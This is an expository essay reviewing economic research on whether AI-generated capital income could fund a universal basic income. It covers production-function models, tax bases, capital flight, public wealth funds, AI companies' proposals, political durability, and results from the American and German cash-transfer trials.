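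The formula does not account for this because it holds the ratio of capital to output at 3.3 however large γ is. At that ratio, capital income reaches 100 per cent of GDP when γ is about 3.6, and the model has no meaningful solution above that. At the threshold of 3.2, just below this limit, capital income is 83 per cent of GDP.

Nayebi applies his formula to several countries' published tax rates as rough stand-ins for the public share. The same rates show how much AI capital income the budget would require:

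| Public share | AI capital income needed after costs | Before costs, if costs are 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (United Arab Emirates) | 122% of GDP | 306% of GDP |
| 14.5% (United States) | 76% | 190% |
| 17% (Singapore) | 65% | 162% |
| 20.6% (Sweden) | 53% | 133% |
| 22% (Norway) | 50% | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan) | 37% | 93% |
| 33% (Nayebi's benchmark) | 33% | 83% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because an AI company's spending on chips and electricity is income for other companies, which governments can also tax. The middle column is the better guide for an economy as a whole. Even by its figures, a country with American or Singaporean tax rates would need AI to earn far more than all capital earns in America now.

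### More capable AI makes the model economy poorer

The model has a deeper problem in how it represents capable AI. Its production function, which turns capital and labour into output, is:

Y = A × [(γα)^(1 − ρ) × K^ρ + (1 − α)^(1 − ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and ρ is 1 − 1/σ, which is negative when the elasticity σ is below one. If γ rises while K and L stay fixed, the first term in the square brackets grows. But the bracket is raised to the power 1/ρ, which is negative, so output falls. In this model, better AI makes a country poorer if its workers and machines stay the same.

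Suppose machines do half of all tasks, the elasticity is 0.5, and the amounts of capital and labour are such that output starts at 1. The function then simplifies to:

output = 1 / (0.5γ² + 0.5)

Doubling γ cuts output from 1 to 0.4. Capital's share of income rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but capital income falls from 0.5 to 0.32, which leaves less to tax. With the paper's central values, raising γ from 1 to 5.6 while capital and labour stay fixed reduces output by 86 per cent.

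This happens because raising γ has the same mathematical effect as giving machines more tasks. At a γ of 2, the same machines have to do twice as many tasks, all of them essential, while people have as many as before. To keep output from falling after γ doubles, the country would need nearly eight times as much capital.

The more obvious method would be to multiply capital by γ, so that a machine with better AI counts as several machines. Nayebi rejected this because the effect of AI on the capital term would then shrink whenever tasks are hard to substitute. He wanted γ to measure how much more economically important the automated tasks become. That is legitimate, but it is different from measuring productivity, which is what the headline result is about.

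The shrinking effect he wanted to avoid is cost disease, and the model assumes the conditions that produce it. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, the two methods give opposite results:

| γ | Output, Nayebi's method | Capital's share | Output, γ multiplying capital | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 80% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 96% | 1.67 | 17% |

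With the paper's central values, multiplying capital by 5.6 raises output by about 18 per cent but reduces capital's share of income from 14 to 6 per cent. Making AI more productive therefore makes the payment harder to fund, because the government could take all capital income and still fall short of the 11 per cent of GDP required.

The figures of 5.6 and 3.2 are therefore weak evidence of how good AI has to be. The budget does not depend on the production function, so a UBI funded from AI still requires capital to receive a large share of national income and the public to receive a large share of that capital income. As long as some essential tasks need people, better machines may not increase capital's share at all. If machines can do every essential task, Growiec and colleagues expect capital's share to approach 100 per cent. A 15 per cent public share of capital income would then raise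 about 15 per cent of GDP, enough for the payment.

### Which taxes would keep working

Governments can tax capital income in several ways, but some of these taxes would raise less money as AI improved. Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals by how each tax base would change as automation progressed.

A token tax is a levy on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by the token. Ownership of AI companies is more concentrated than ownership of capital in general, so taxing them might reduce inequality more than a broad capital tax would. But Growiec and colleagues find that the tax's effect fades as software's share of income falls toward zero. A 50 per cent tax raises 5 per cent of GDP if AI services earn 10 per cent of national income, but only 0.5 per cent if they earn 1 per cent.

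A capital tax does better because it covers the chips and robots that the software needs, and it keeps its base as long as that hardware stays scarce.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. The price of a token today covers chips and electricity as well as software, so a token tax would partly be a tax on hardware. A legislature could also tax a fixed amount per token instead of a percentage of the price. This would raise money even if tokens became very cheap, but at some point the tax would far exceed the cost of the computing and discourage people from using AI.

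| Tax base | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in general | Grows as machines replace workers | Owners can move it or hide it |
| Chips and robots | Covers the scarcest capital | A country that taxes them alone may drive away new data centres |
| Tokens | Reaches concentrated AI profits early | Shrinks as software becomes plentiful |
| Land | Cannot leave the country | Too small at present |
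| Energy | Utilities already meter it | Companies can use less of it |
| Consumption | Does little to discourage investment | Takes a larger share from people who spend all they have |

Economists like land taxes because nobody can avoid them by moving land abroad or making less of it. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources, including land, earn less than 5 per cent of national income, a share that has been fairly steady. Even if the American government could collect 5 per cent of GDP this way, it could pay each resident only about $4,800 a year. It is also hard to separate the value of a site from the value of the building on it. The tax could raise more if land becomes more valuable as other things get cheaper, as it may, but the steady share so far suggests this could take a long time.

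Consumption taxes may work best during the transition, according to research that Growiec and colleagues review. These taxes exempt income that people save and invest, and they raise money whether people live on wages, profits or grants. Consumption is now about two thirds of American GDP, so the $12,000 payment would require a rate of roughly 18 per cent on top of existing taxes. Recipients would pay part of the grant back in tax when they spent it.

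A consumption tax stops working if most output goes into building more machines. In the earlier example of explosive growth, owners spent three quarters of the output on new machines and left a quarter for consumption. The same payment would then require a consumption tax of about 50 per cent, so the government would have to tax the machines.

Competition between AI companies can shrink the tax base, because if many companies sell equally good AI, prices fall toward costs and leave little profit to tax. Nayebi finds that a UBI is easier to fund when a few companies dominate, because they earn more. He does not recommend monopoly, which brings high prices, dependence on a few suppliers and political power for their owners. Customers gain from the lower prices that competition brings, but people with no income still cannot buy much.

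### Capital flight

A capital tax raises money only if the capital, or at least the profit, stays where the government can tax it. AI companies can charge their foreign branches for the use of models, sell computing through subsidiaries, and hold their patents in low-tax countries. Nayebi counts all such avoidance as a reduction in Θ, the public's share, so Θ may be low even when the official tax rate is high. Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens to flourish unless governments cooperate.

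Physical capital is harder to move than profits. A company cannot move a running data centre out of Virginia, but it can build its next one in Abu Dhabi. A sudden tax on existing data centres would therefore raise money at first but lose part of its base over the following years. This might happen quickly, because companies replace their chips often.

Governments can limit the losses by taxing payments to foreign companies as the money leaves the country. They can also base a company's contribution on its sales to domestic customers, an idea that Growiec and colleagues describe. An AI company that moved its head office to Dubai would then still owe the same contribution on its American sales.

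Growiec and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which countries agree to cap the production of chips and robots, sell permits to build them, and use the revenue to fund a "Citizen's Dividend". Permits work much like a tax on capital, but they are harder to evade because companies would have to pay before building anything. The scheme depends on governments agreeing to the cap, and a country that refused could attract the factories.

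The problem is worse for countries that mostly import AI. If a Kenyan company replaces its accountants with an American model, the accountants lose their wages and much of the profit goes to America. Kenya can tax the payments or the customers, but it can't tax the rest of the profit. Universal basic income is usually a national policy, so an American UBI wouldn't cover the Kenyan accountants.

### What a UBI would do to today's economy

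Economists have simulated large UBIs in economies where most people still work, often with discouraging results. *Universal Basic Income in an Entrepreneurial Economy* (Awal and Hashmi, 2025) models a payment of $10,000 a year, in 2019 dollars, to every American adult. People in the model choose whether to go to college, how much to work and save, and whether to start a business. The government funds the UBI by raising everyone's income tax bill by 43 per cent, so a person who paid $10,000 before would pay $14,300.

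The UBI lowers average welfare by as much as cutting everyone's consumption by 6.2 per cent would. Most of the damage comes from lower saving. Higher taxes give people less reason to save, so there is less money to lend, and the interest rate rises from 5.6 to 11.9 per cent. More people start businesses because the grant gives them something to live on, but their businesses are smaller because borrowing is expensive. GDP per head falls by about 20 per cent.

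The payment reduces inequality. The richest fifth's share of income falls from 65 to 52 per cent, and its share of wealth from 85 to 65 per cent. Workers, pensioners and people without degrees gain, while entrepreneurs and graduates lose.

The choice of tax changes the result completely:

| How the government pays for the $10,000 UBI | Change in average welfare |
|---|---|
| Higher income taxes | −6.2% |
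| A 2.2% yearly tax on wealth | −2.1% |
| Raising the consumption tax from 5% to 12.3% | +3.7% |

When Awal and Hashmi held the amount of capital fixed, the loss under income taxes was much smaller. They conclude that redistribution does little harm in itself, and that the loss comes from taxes that discourage saving and investment.

Their estimate of the cost, 7.8 per cent of GDP, looks too low. The United States had about 255 million adults and a GDP of about $21.4 trillion in 2019, so paying each adult $10,000 would have cost about 12 per cent of GDP. The simulated payment may therefore be a smaller share of the economy than a real $10,000 payment would be. Losses in the model grow with the size of the payment, so a real $10,000 UBI funded by income taxes could do more harm than they report. The comparison between taxes is more reliable than any of the three percentages.

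Other models broadly agree. Awal and Hashmi describe one by Daruich and Fernández in which a similar UBI lowers the welfare of adults alive at the start by 6 per cent and that of people born later by 22 per cent. The UBI eventually adds 34.7 percentage points to the average marginal tax rate on wages. In Luduvice's model, however, a large UBI funded by consumption taxes makes people better off. All of these simulations compare whole economies over long periods, which no experiment can do, but their results depend on assumptions about how people would respond to much higher taxes.

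### What full automation would change

A UBI can harm today's economy by discouraging work and investment. Full automation would remove the first problem, because if machines do all the essential work, output hardly falls when people stop working.

The second problem would matter more, because machines would produce everything. In the explosive-growth example, the economy grew by 30 per cent a year. Suppose the government took 20 per cent of the output and gave it to people who spent it all. Growth would fall to 24 per cent, and after ten years the economy would be 8.6 times its original size instead of 13.8. The country as a whole would lose a lot of output, but anyone who owned no machines would still prefer the smaller economy with the payment.

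The government would also have to replace the taxes that workers pay now. Awal and Hashmi put government spending at 21 per cent of GDP before any UBI. The UBI would add 12 per cent, bringing the total to about a third of GDP. Nearly all of that would have to come from the owners of capital or from consumption. A public share of 15 per cent would cover the UBI but leave little for schools, hospitals or the army.

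Economic growth would make a basic income much easier to fund. Paying $12,000 a person would cost 12.4 per cent of GDP today, 6 per cent if GDP doubled and 1.2 per cent if it rose tenfold. But Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, and they suggest tying it to total output or to capital income. If the payment stayed at 12.4 per cent of GDP, it would rise to $120,000 a person if the economy grew tenfold and the population stayed the same. Musk's universal high income would then take no larger a share of the economy than a basic income would today.

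A UBI could be hardest to fund before full automation, when AI has taken many jobs but some essential work still needs people. Capital may not yet earn enough to pay for it, so most of the money would have to come from taxing the wages of people who still have jobs. Those taxes could discourage work that machines cannot do, while millions of others already need the payment.

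## Cash, capital or services, and whether the sharing would last

Even if AI produced enough taxable income to support everyone, a government would have to decide whether to give people cash, shares or services, and people would need to know that the support would last. Employers pay wages because they need the work. If nobody needed a person's work, there would have to be some other reason to keep paying them.

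### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give citizens. They take AGI (artificial general intelligence) to include robots that can do physical work.

Philanthropy gives citizens no control, because the owners of the machines choose to support everyone else. A UBI gives citizens a little control, because they elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund adds to this, because the state owns shares for its citizens and can vote at shareholder meetings and collect dividends even from a company that moves abroad. Universal basic capital puts the shares in citizens' own names.

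Trammell and Ho also describe a deliberately extreme version in which each citizen owns actual equipment and has a "kill switch" that can shut it down or destroy it.

Universal basic services give people free necessities, such as housing, food and transport, instead of the cash they would get from a UBI. A state could pay for these services from taxes or a fund.

| Scheme | What people receive | Who controls the capital | How it could fail |
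|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | Private owners | Donors stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Cash | Private owners, within the law | A government cuts the payment |
| Universal basic services | Housing, food, care | Private owners or the state | A government lets the services decay |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services | The state | Politicians spend the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares | Citizens | People sell their shares too cheaply |

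The ranking is rough. A democratic state that votes with a large block of shares may influence a company more than millions of small shareholders would, and some shares carry no votes.

A government could also hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might not. People may save too little or invest badly. If most people sold their shares, the few remaining owners could become powerful enough to threaten everyone else. And a large fund can make investments closed to small savers, such as stakes in private companies.

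Russia's experience shows a risk of the first two. In 1992 the country gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs quickly for little money, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry, though rigged auctions later in the decade also contributed. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their wealth in an emergency. Someone would also have to find shares for each baby, which a state fund does not need to do.

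### Alaska and Norway

Alaska and Norway, both oil producers, have run large public funds for decades. Alaska's Permanent Fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Norway uses its fund to help pay for public services, an approach Trammell and Ho consider closer to universal basic services.

Alaska has paid its dividend for more than forty years, but the amount has been much less secure. After oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend, leaving each resident with $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators have to approve the dividend annually, like other spending. In 2025 residents received $1,000, the same as in 1982, when a dollar bought about three times as much.

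Norway has been more careful. Its fund invests only abroad, and governments aim to spend about 3 per cent of it a year, roughly what they expect it to earn after inflation. The fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or about $360,000 per Norwegian. Three per cent of that is nearly $11,000 a year, close to the $12,000 grant.

Few countries could copy Norway, which had three decades of large oil revenues and fewer than six million people. A fund that paid every American $12,000 a year by drawing the same 3 per cent would need $137 trillion, about four times American GDP. At the ratio of capital to output that Nayebi uses, all the capital in the country is worth only about $109 trillion. Until AI had made capital much more valuable, a public fund could therefore only supplement taxes.

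### What AI leaders now propose

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, warns that the economy could get stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. He would first slow job losses with tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs and with wage insurance, which makes up the difference for people who have to take a lower-paid job. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would turn to long-term income support. He suggests a UBI paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or by a higher capital gains tax, and mentions universal capital accounts as another possibility.

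Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the essay, ties its proposals for the United States to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it proposes opening existing investment accounts to more people and allowing the accounts, which can now hold only index funds, to hold stakes in AI companies. It also proposes funding training and wage insurance. At 10 per cent, the priority would be larger unemployment benefits, with extra help for the worst-hit industries. If unemployment reached an "unprecedented" level, the government would have to replace the income of much of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or shares.

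American unemployment was then 4.3 per cent (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys*), so the first scenario was already close. The utopian case is about the third scenario, where Anthropic says it is less certain of the answers. The unemployment rate could also miss much of the damage, because it excludes people who have given up looking for work. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages and labour's share of income.

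The company says it is willing to help fund these responses. So far it has pledged $350 million, about two days' revenue at its third-quarter rate, for policy research and a fellowship programme.

Altman has moved away from cash. In 2024 he raised the idea of "universal basic compute", which TechSpot describes as a share of a future model's computing power that each person could use, resell or donate. In May 2026 he told *The Atlantic* that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* (Weeks) quotes him as favouring "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". In June he told CNBC (2026) that it was "horrible" to offer people some basic income and no real role.

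The value of a compute share would depend on how the government defined it. A fixed number of chip hours would lose value as computing got cheaper, while a fixed percentage of all computing would keep its value better, especially under full automation, when hardware is the scarce input. But most people need food and housing more than computing power, so they would sell their share, and their income would rise and fall with its market price.

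OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which the company calls "early and exploratory", proposes a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen. The fund could invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Futurism's *Market Intelligence* objects that this would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. That is a fair objection, but a fund can reduce the problem by owning many kinds of company and basing its payments on its average value over several years. Norway's fund lost about 23 per cent in 2008, but the government did not have to cut spending to match.

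The proposed stakes in AI companies are also small compared with the promises. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, describes a *Financial Times* report that Altman had suggested giving 5 per cent of leading AI companies to American public funds. Senator Bernie Sanders wants half. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, notes that there is no legal mechanism for this.

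At that $850 billion valuation, a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI is worth about $124 per American. Spending it at Norway's rate would give each person less than $4 a year, and the half that Sanders proposes would give about $37. If all the AI companies were together worth twenty times as much as OpenAI, a 5 per cent stake in them would pay each person about $75 a year. The payments would grow with the companies, but they could replace wages only if those companies came to earn a large part of national income.

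A government that owns AI companies also has a reason to regulate them lightly, because strict rules could lower its dividends. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A fund that owned a little of every industry would have less reason to favour AI.

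In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba announced $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation for research and trials. They also raised the idea of a tax rate or dividend that adjusts when labour's share of income changes. This might make the sharing last longer, because increases would happen unless legislators acted to stop them.

### Would owners support people they did not need?

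Many critics think that payments from AI would not last even if a government started them. Trammell and Ho describe the argument, which comes down to three premises:

1. Elites accepted democracy and the welfare state partly because they needed workers.
2. Advanced AI would remove that need.
3. Without it, elites would eventually stop paying, because only goodwill would hold them to it.

History gives the first premise some support. Industrial employers benefited from workers who could read, and factories brought workers together in cities. Literacy and city life also made it easier for people to organise strikes when elites refused them the vote. Trammell and Ho say only that this may partly explain why more people got the vote. Fear of revolution and the need for soldiers probably mattered too.

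Employers' need for workers could also make welfare less generous. In 1834 the British Parliament set out to restrict relief for able-bodied paupers to workhouses, which officials deliberately made unpleasant so that people would prefer almost any job. Owners who needed no workers would have one less reason to keep payments low.

Full automation would remove the need for workers, so strikes would have no effect. If some essential tasks still needed people, workers such as electricians could bring a country to a halt by striking, but they might strike against the taxes that support everyone else.

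Rulers also need people to enforce their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that professional soldiers would be more likely to object to. Losing that protection may be more dangerous for citizens than losing the power to strike.

The third premise is the weakest. The Gulf monarchies get most of their income from oil and rely on foreigners for most private-sector work, yet they have given their citizens cheap fuel, free health care and government jobs for decades. In January 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait announced a grant of 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, for every citizen. The official reason was a set of national anniversaries, but fear of unrest probably played a part. These states show that payments can continue when rulers have little need of their citizens' labour. They are a less encouraging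 example for democracy, since their citizens have little say in who rules them.

Trammell and Ho reply that every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour employers do not value much, including disabled people and especially the old.

Pensioners are a favourable example because they vote, usually in greater numbers than the young. Most also worked for decades, so other people feel they have earned their pensions, and today's workers expect to need one too. People who had never had a job would still have the vote, but they could not claim to have earned their support. People with severe disabilities from birth are a better comparison, since many have never worked and they are too few to decide elections, though they too have relatives who vote. Rich countries do support them, but often less generously than pensioners and after much stricter checks.

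Voting would protect the payments better if nearly everyone lived on them, because a party that promised to abolish them could hardly win a fair election. The greater danger is that owners would bypass the voters by buying influence or backing a government that stopped holding fair elections.

The rich might also make one another pay taxes. Trammell and Ho point out that when a rich person cheats on taxes today, other rich people's taxes fund the courts that punish them. Each rich person pays because the rest would enforce the rule. But the same reasoning could support a system in which robot owners punished each other for not giving to charity, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that. A shock could end such an arrangement, or the owners could agree on a new one, which would be easier if there were only a few of them.

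Shares would give citizens somewhat more security than a UBI. A government can cut a cash payment in an ordinary budget, but to confiscate shares it would have to weaken the property law that also protects large owners. Legal ownership still depends on courts, whereas the kill switches would let citizens withdraw their machines from production themselves, much as strikers withdraw their labour. The threat would work only if many people acted together, and a hacker who gained control of the switches could cause a disaster.

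### Paying people to remain customers

Robert Reich, a former American labour secretary whom Knight quotes, gives another reason owners might share. He expects the leaders of AI companies to realise that they will need a public with enough money to buy what AI produces.

Saint-Paul (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, The Collapse of the Middle Class, and Oligarchiy*, tests this idea with a model in which a group of owners holds all political power. People buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, and one owner controls the modern way of making each good. AI has wiped out the wages of skilled workers, so everyone lives on the same unskilled wage plus any UBI, which the government funds by taxing the owners' profits. The number of goods an ordinary person can afford is:

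goods = wage / [price × (1 − tax rate) + cost × tax rate]

Suppose the wage is 10, and each good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. With no tax, people buy ten goods, and the ten owners earn 0.5 each, or 5 in total. A 50 per cent tax on profits pays for a UBI of 3.33, so people can buy 13.33 goods. Each owner now keeps 0.25 per good, and total profit after tax falls to 3.33.

The owner of the thirteenth good gains, because ordinary people could not afford it before. If that owner alone set policy, the UBI would be just large enough for them to buy it. The owners of the first ten goods lose half their profits. Saint-Paul finds that when all the owners can lobby, each offering politicians money for a preferred tax rate, the result is no tax and no UBI. Together the owners would pay the full cost of the UBI but get back only the profit on what people buy with it. In the example, the UBI costs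 them 3.33 and raises their profits before tax by 1.67.

The owners could also block AI to preserve a well-paid middle class. Saint-Paul finds that they would do so if taxes under AI would be high enough, or in some cases if they valued their companies' survival for its own sake.

The model leaves out voters, so it cannot predict what a democracy would do. It also assumes that unskilled labour keeps its value, but full automation would end that value. Still, it is a good reply to anyone who expects the owners' need for customers to be enough. Reich himself calls it only part of the answer.

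### Whether the promise serves the companies

In *AI, universal basic income, and power*, Bélisle-Pipon (2025) argues that the promise of a UBI already benefits the technology elite, whether or not anyone ever pays it. He borrows the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "symbolic violence", meaning domination that works because the people under it accept it as natural. On this view, executives who promise a UBI look like benefactors and win public permission to put AI everywhere, while everyone else becomes a passive recipient and stops asking who should own and govern the technology. A UBI might make most people more equal to one another while the technology's owners pulled further ahead.

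Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, is similarly suspicious of OpenAI's paper, as his title suggests.

A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Bélisle-Pipon's theory is also hard to test, because he would count public support for an AI-funded UBI as a sign that people had misunderstood their position. His charge applies more to Musk, who has promised cheques without saying who would pay for them, than to proposals to tax AI companies or give away their shares. Still, Amodei's essay names two possible taxes without giving a rate for either. An AI company would give much better evidence of sincerity by lobbying for a specific and expensive tax on itself.

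### The Engels pause

Even if workers eventually gain from a new technology, they may wait decades. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, points to Britain between about 1760 and 1840, when output per head rose but real wages barely did and labour's share of income fell. Economic historians call this the Engels pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of England's factory towns in the 1840s. Life expectancy in England and Wales stagnated until the 1870s, partly because industrial cities were dirty and crowded. A typical person born at the start of the boom had finished working before seeing any benefit from it.

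Stevenson thinks something similar could happen early in an AI transition. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a few companies could capture most of the value before typical wages rose.

Modern governments have advantages that Britain lacked. Fewer than one British adult in ten could vote in 1840, and the country had no income tax for most of the period. When the pandemic closed workplaces in 2020, many governments sent people money within weeks. Even a pause a tenth as long as Britain's would last eight years, and without such payments most families would run out of savings long before it ended.

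The pause ended because industry kept growing and needed more workers, so employers eventually had to pay them more. If AI can do all the work, wages will not catch up later, and people without capital will gain only from lower prices and whatever governments or owners choose to pass on.

### People in countries without AI companies

Foreigners are in the weakest position, because they cannot vote in the countries where the AI companies are and those companies may not need their labour. The Gulf states are again a discouraging example, since foreigners do most of the private-sector work there but receive few of the benefits that oil pays for.

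None of the AI leaders' recent plans includes a cash payment to people abroad. Anthropic wrote its framework for the United States, though it says the principles are meant to be global. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, coordinate economic support and spread the benefits of AI among its members, for example by approving new drugs under common rules. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. Until then, people under governments that stayed out would get the least, although most of them have no say in the decision.

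Foreign aid gives some idea of how much rich countries will share out of goodwill. They gave about $212 billion in 2024, or roughly $30 for each person in the poorer countries. That was 0.33 per cent of the donors' national income, less than half the 0.7 per cent target that the United Nations adopted in 1970. Governments might give more if AI made them much richer, but most still miss the target after decades of economic growth.

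A country can also share in AI profits by buying shares in foreign companies. Norway has no leading AI company, but its sovereign wealth fund owns shares in thousands of foreign businesses, including the big American technology firms. Poor countries do not have the savings to do this. To pay each of Kenya's 57 million people $100 a year, a fund paying out 3% of its value annually, Norway's rate, would need about $190 billion, which is more than Kenya produces in a year.

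Some countries have other things to bargain with. The Netherlands makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and the Democratic Republic of Congo has much of the world's cobalt. A country without such assets would depend mostly on generosity.

Lower prices may help such countries more than payments do. Siddarth and Zaremba expect AI to be most useful where expertise is scarce, because it can give people medical, legal and financial guidance they could not get before. A Kenyan farmer could benefit from this guidance without owning a share of the company that provides it. The Kenyan accountants who lost their jobs to an American model would get the cheap advice too, but they would still have no income.

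## What cash experiments show

All the plans for sharing the proceeds of AI assume that people could live well on an income they did not earn. Economists have tested part of this assumption by giving people cash for months or years and comparing them with similar people who received little or nothing. For a fully automated economy, the results for health, time use and life satisfaction matter more than whether recipients stop working, which is the main subject of public argument about these trials.

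### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

The most detailed American trial began with an idea Altman promoted in 2016, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities working with the research group OpenResearch paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were 21 to 40 years old, and their average household income was about $29,900. The larger payment came to $12,000 a year, the same as the grant costed earlier, and raised average household income by about 40 per cent.

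*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) draws on surveys, phone diaries and the earnings records that employers send to state agencies. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes ended up about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less. For each dollar the charities paid, the household earned about 29 cents less.

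The estimated effect on employment depends on the data source. Recipients were 2.2 percentage points less likely to have a job according to surveys, and 6.6 points less likely according to employers' records, which miss most gig work. In the current version of the paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that labour market participation fell by 4.1 points.

Recipients spent the extra time mainly on leisure, and did not spend more time on childcare, exercise or improving their skills. Their jobs were no better than the control group's, although supporters of basic income often hope that cash will let people hold out for a better one. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Supporters also often hope that cash will help people start businesses. Recipients were more interested in doing so, but did not clearly start more of them. People in their twenties may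 have studied more, though that result is uncertain.

Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year, but by the second year the difference was small and statistically insignificant. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern for stress and having enough to eat. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but neither their own reports nor clinical tests showed better physical health. Their mental health was no better after the first year.

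Working less may still have been good for the recipients. They could have kept their hours and spent the whole payment, and many preferred some free time. Vivalt and colleagues make this fair point, but it is hard to reconcile with surveys in which the same people were no more satisfied, even with the time they had for enjoyable things.

### €1,200 a month in Germany

A German trial had much more positive results. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid participants €1,200 a month for three years from 2021, with money from about 140,000 private donors. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, 122 people received the payments. The main papers compare 107 of them with a control group of 1,580. All were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone when they joined.

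*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) used administrative records and found almost no difference in employment between recipients and the comparison group. About 3 per cent of recipients seem to have moved to part-time work, and in surveys recipients reported working 1.3 fewer hours a week, but both effects could be due to chance.

*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found large gains in well-being. Life satisfaction rose by 0.35 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers differ. That is enough to move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 64 per cent of it. Mental health improved by 0.31 SD and sense of purpose by 0.25 SD. Recipients spent 1.3 hours a week more with friends and gave 7 to 8 per cent of the money to relatives, friends or charity.

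A March 2026 update to the paper added a survey taken 18 months after the last payment. A combined index of mental health and well-being was 0.38 standard deviations higher among recipients during the programme and still 0.36 higher in the later survey. Only the gain in satisfaction with income faded, which fell by about half during the programme and was insignificant afterwards.

| | Texas and Illinois | Germany |
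|---|---|---|
| Recipients studied | 1,000 | 107 |
| Average household at the start | 3 people | 1 person |
| In paid work at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Payment compared with household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Change in weekly hours | −1.4 | −1.3, could be chance |
| Change in employment | −4.1 points | −0.3 points, could be chance |
| Share of payment saved | Little or none | More than a third |
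| Gain in well-being | Gone by year two | Still there 18 months after payments ended |

### The results for work are closer than they look

The American and German trials had more similar effects on work than newspaper readers might think. Weekly hours fell by almost the same amount in both, but the fall was statistically significant only in the American trial, which had about nine times as many recipients. Bernhard and colleagues could rule out changes in employment of more than 5 percentage points in either direction, but not a fall of 4.1 points.

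The results for earnings were similar. German employers spent about €145 a month less on each recipient, or 12 cents for each euro of basic income, though this could also be due to chance. American recipients' incomes, excluding the payments, fell by 16 cents for each dollar they received. Recipients in the two countries most likely differed in how they cut back on work. Some Germans probably moved to part-time jobs, while more Americans spent time without a job. The average gap between jobs in the American trial lengthened from 7.8 months to 8.6.

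Neither trial supports the fear that people would leave work in large numbers. WU Vienna, where one of the German researchers works, reports that both the public and academic experts had expected a much larger effect. Vivalt and colleagues asked American economists to predict their results, and the average forecast for employment was only slightly too optimistic.

Reviews of smaller American pilots find better results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that were randomised and published employment results, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of those 30 paid at least 500 people, so most of the individual results are imprecise. The payments were also smaller than OpenResearch's.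 All the pilots together gave $481 million to more than 40,000 people, an average of less than about $12,000 each, which is a third of what OpenResearch's recipients got.

The advocacy group Economic Security Project goes further in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), which concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. The report combines randomised trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts, which could mistake the economy's recovery from the pandemic for an effect of the cash. In the trial described in OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, employment among recipients rose from 58 to 72 per cent, but it rose slightly more in the control group, from 59 to 74 per cent.

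### Why well-being lasted in one trial and not the other

The American and German trials conflict on well-being. According to Bohmann and colleagues, the American trial rules out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations. The lower end of the margin of error around the German estimate is about 0.16 standard deviations.

Bohmann and colleagues think the main reason is that each German recipient controlled the whole payment. An American recipient typically shared $1,000 with two other people, who may have needed it for rent or food. Many Americans in the trial were also poorer, and 22 per cent of the sample were single mothers. Germany's health insurance and welfare state already covered many of the emergencies that can use up extra cash, so Germans could put more of theirs towards travel, friends and savings.

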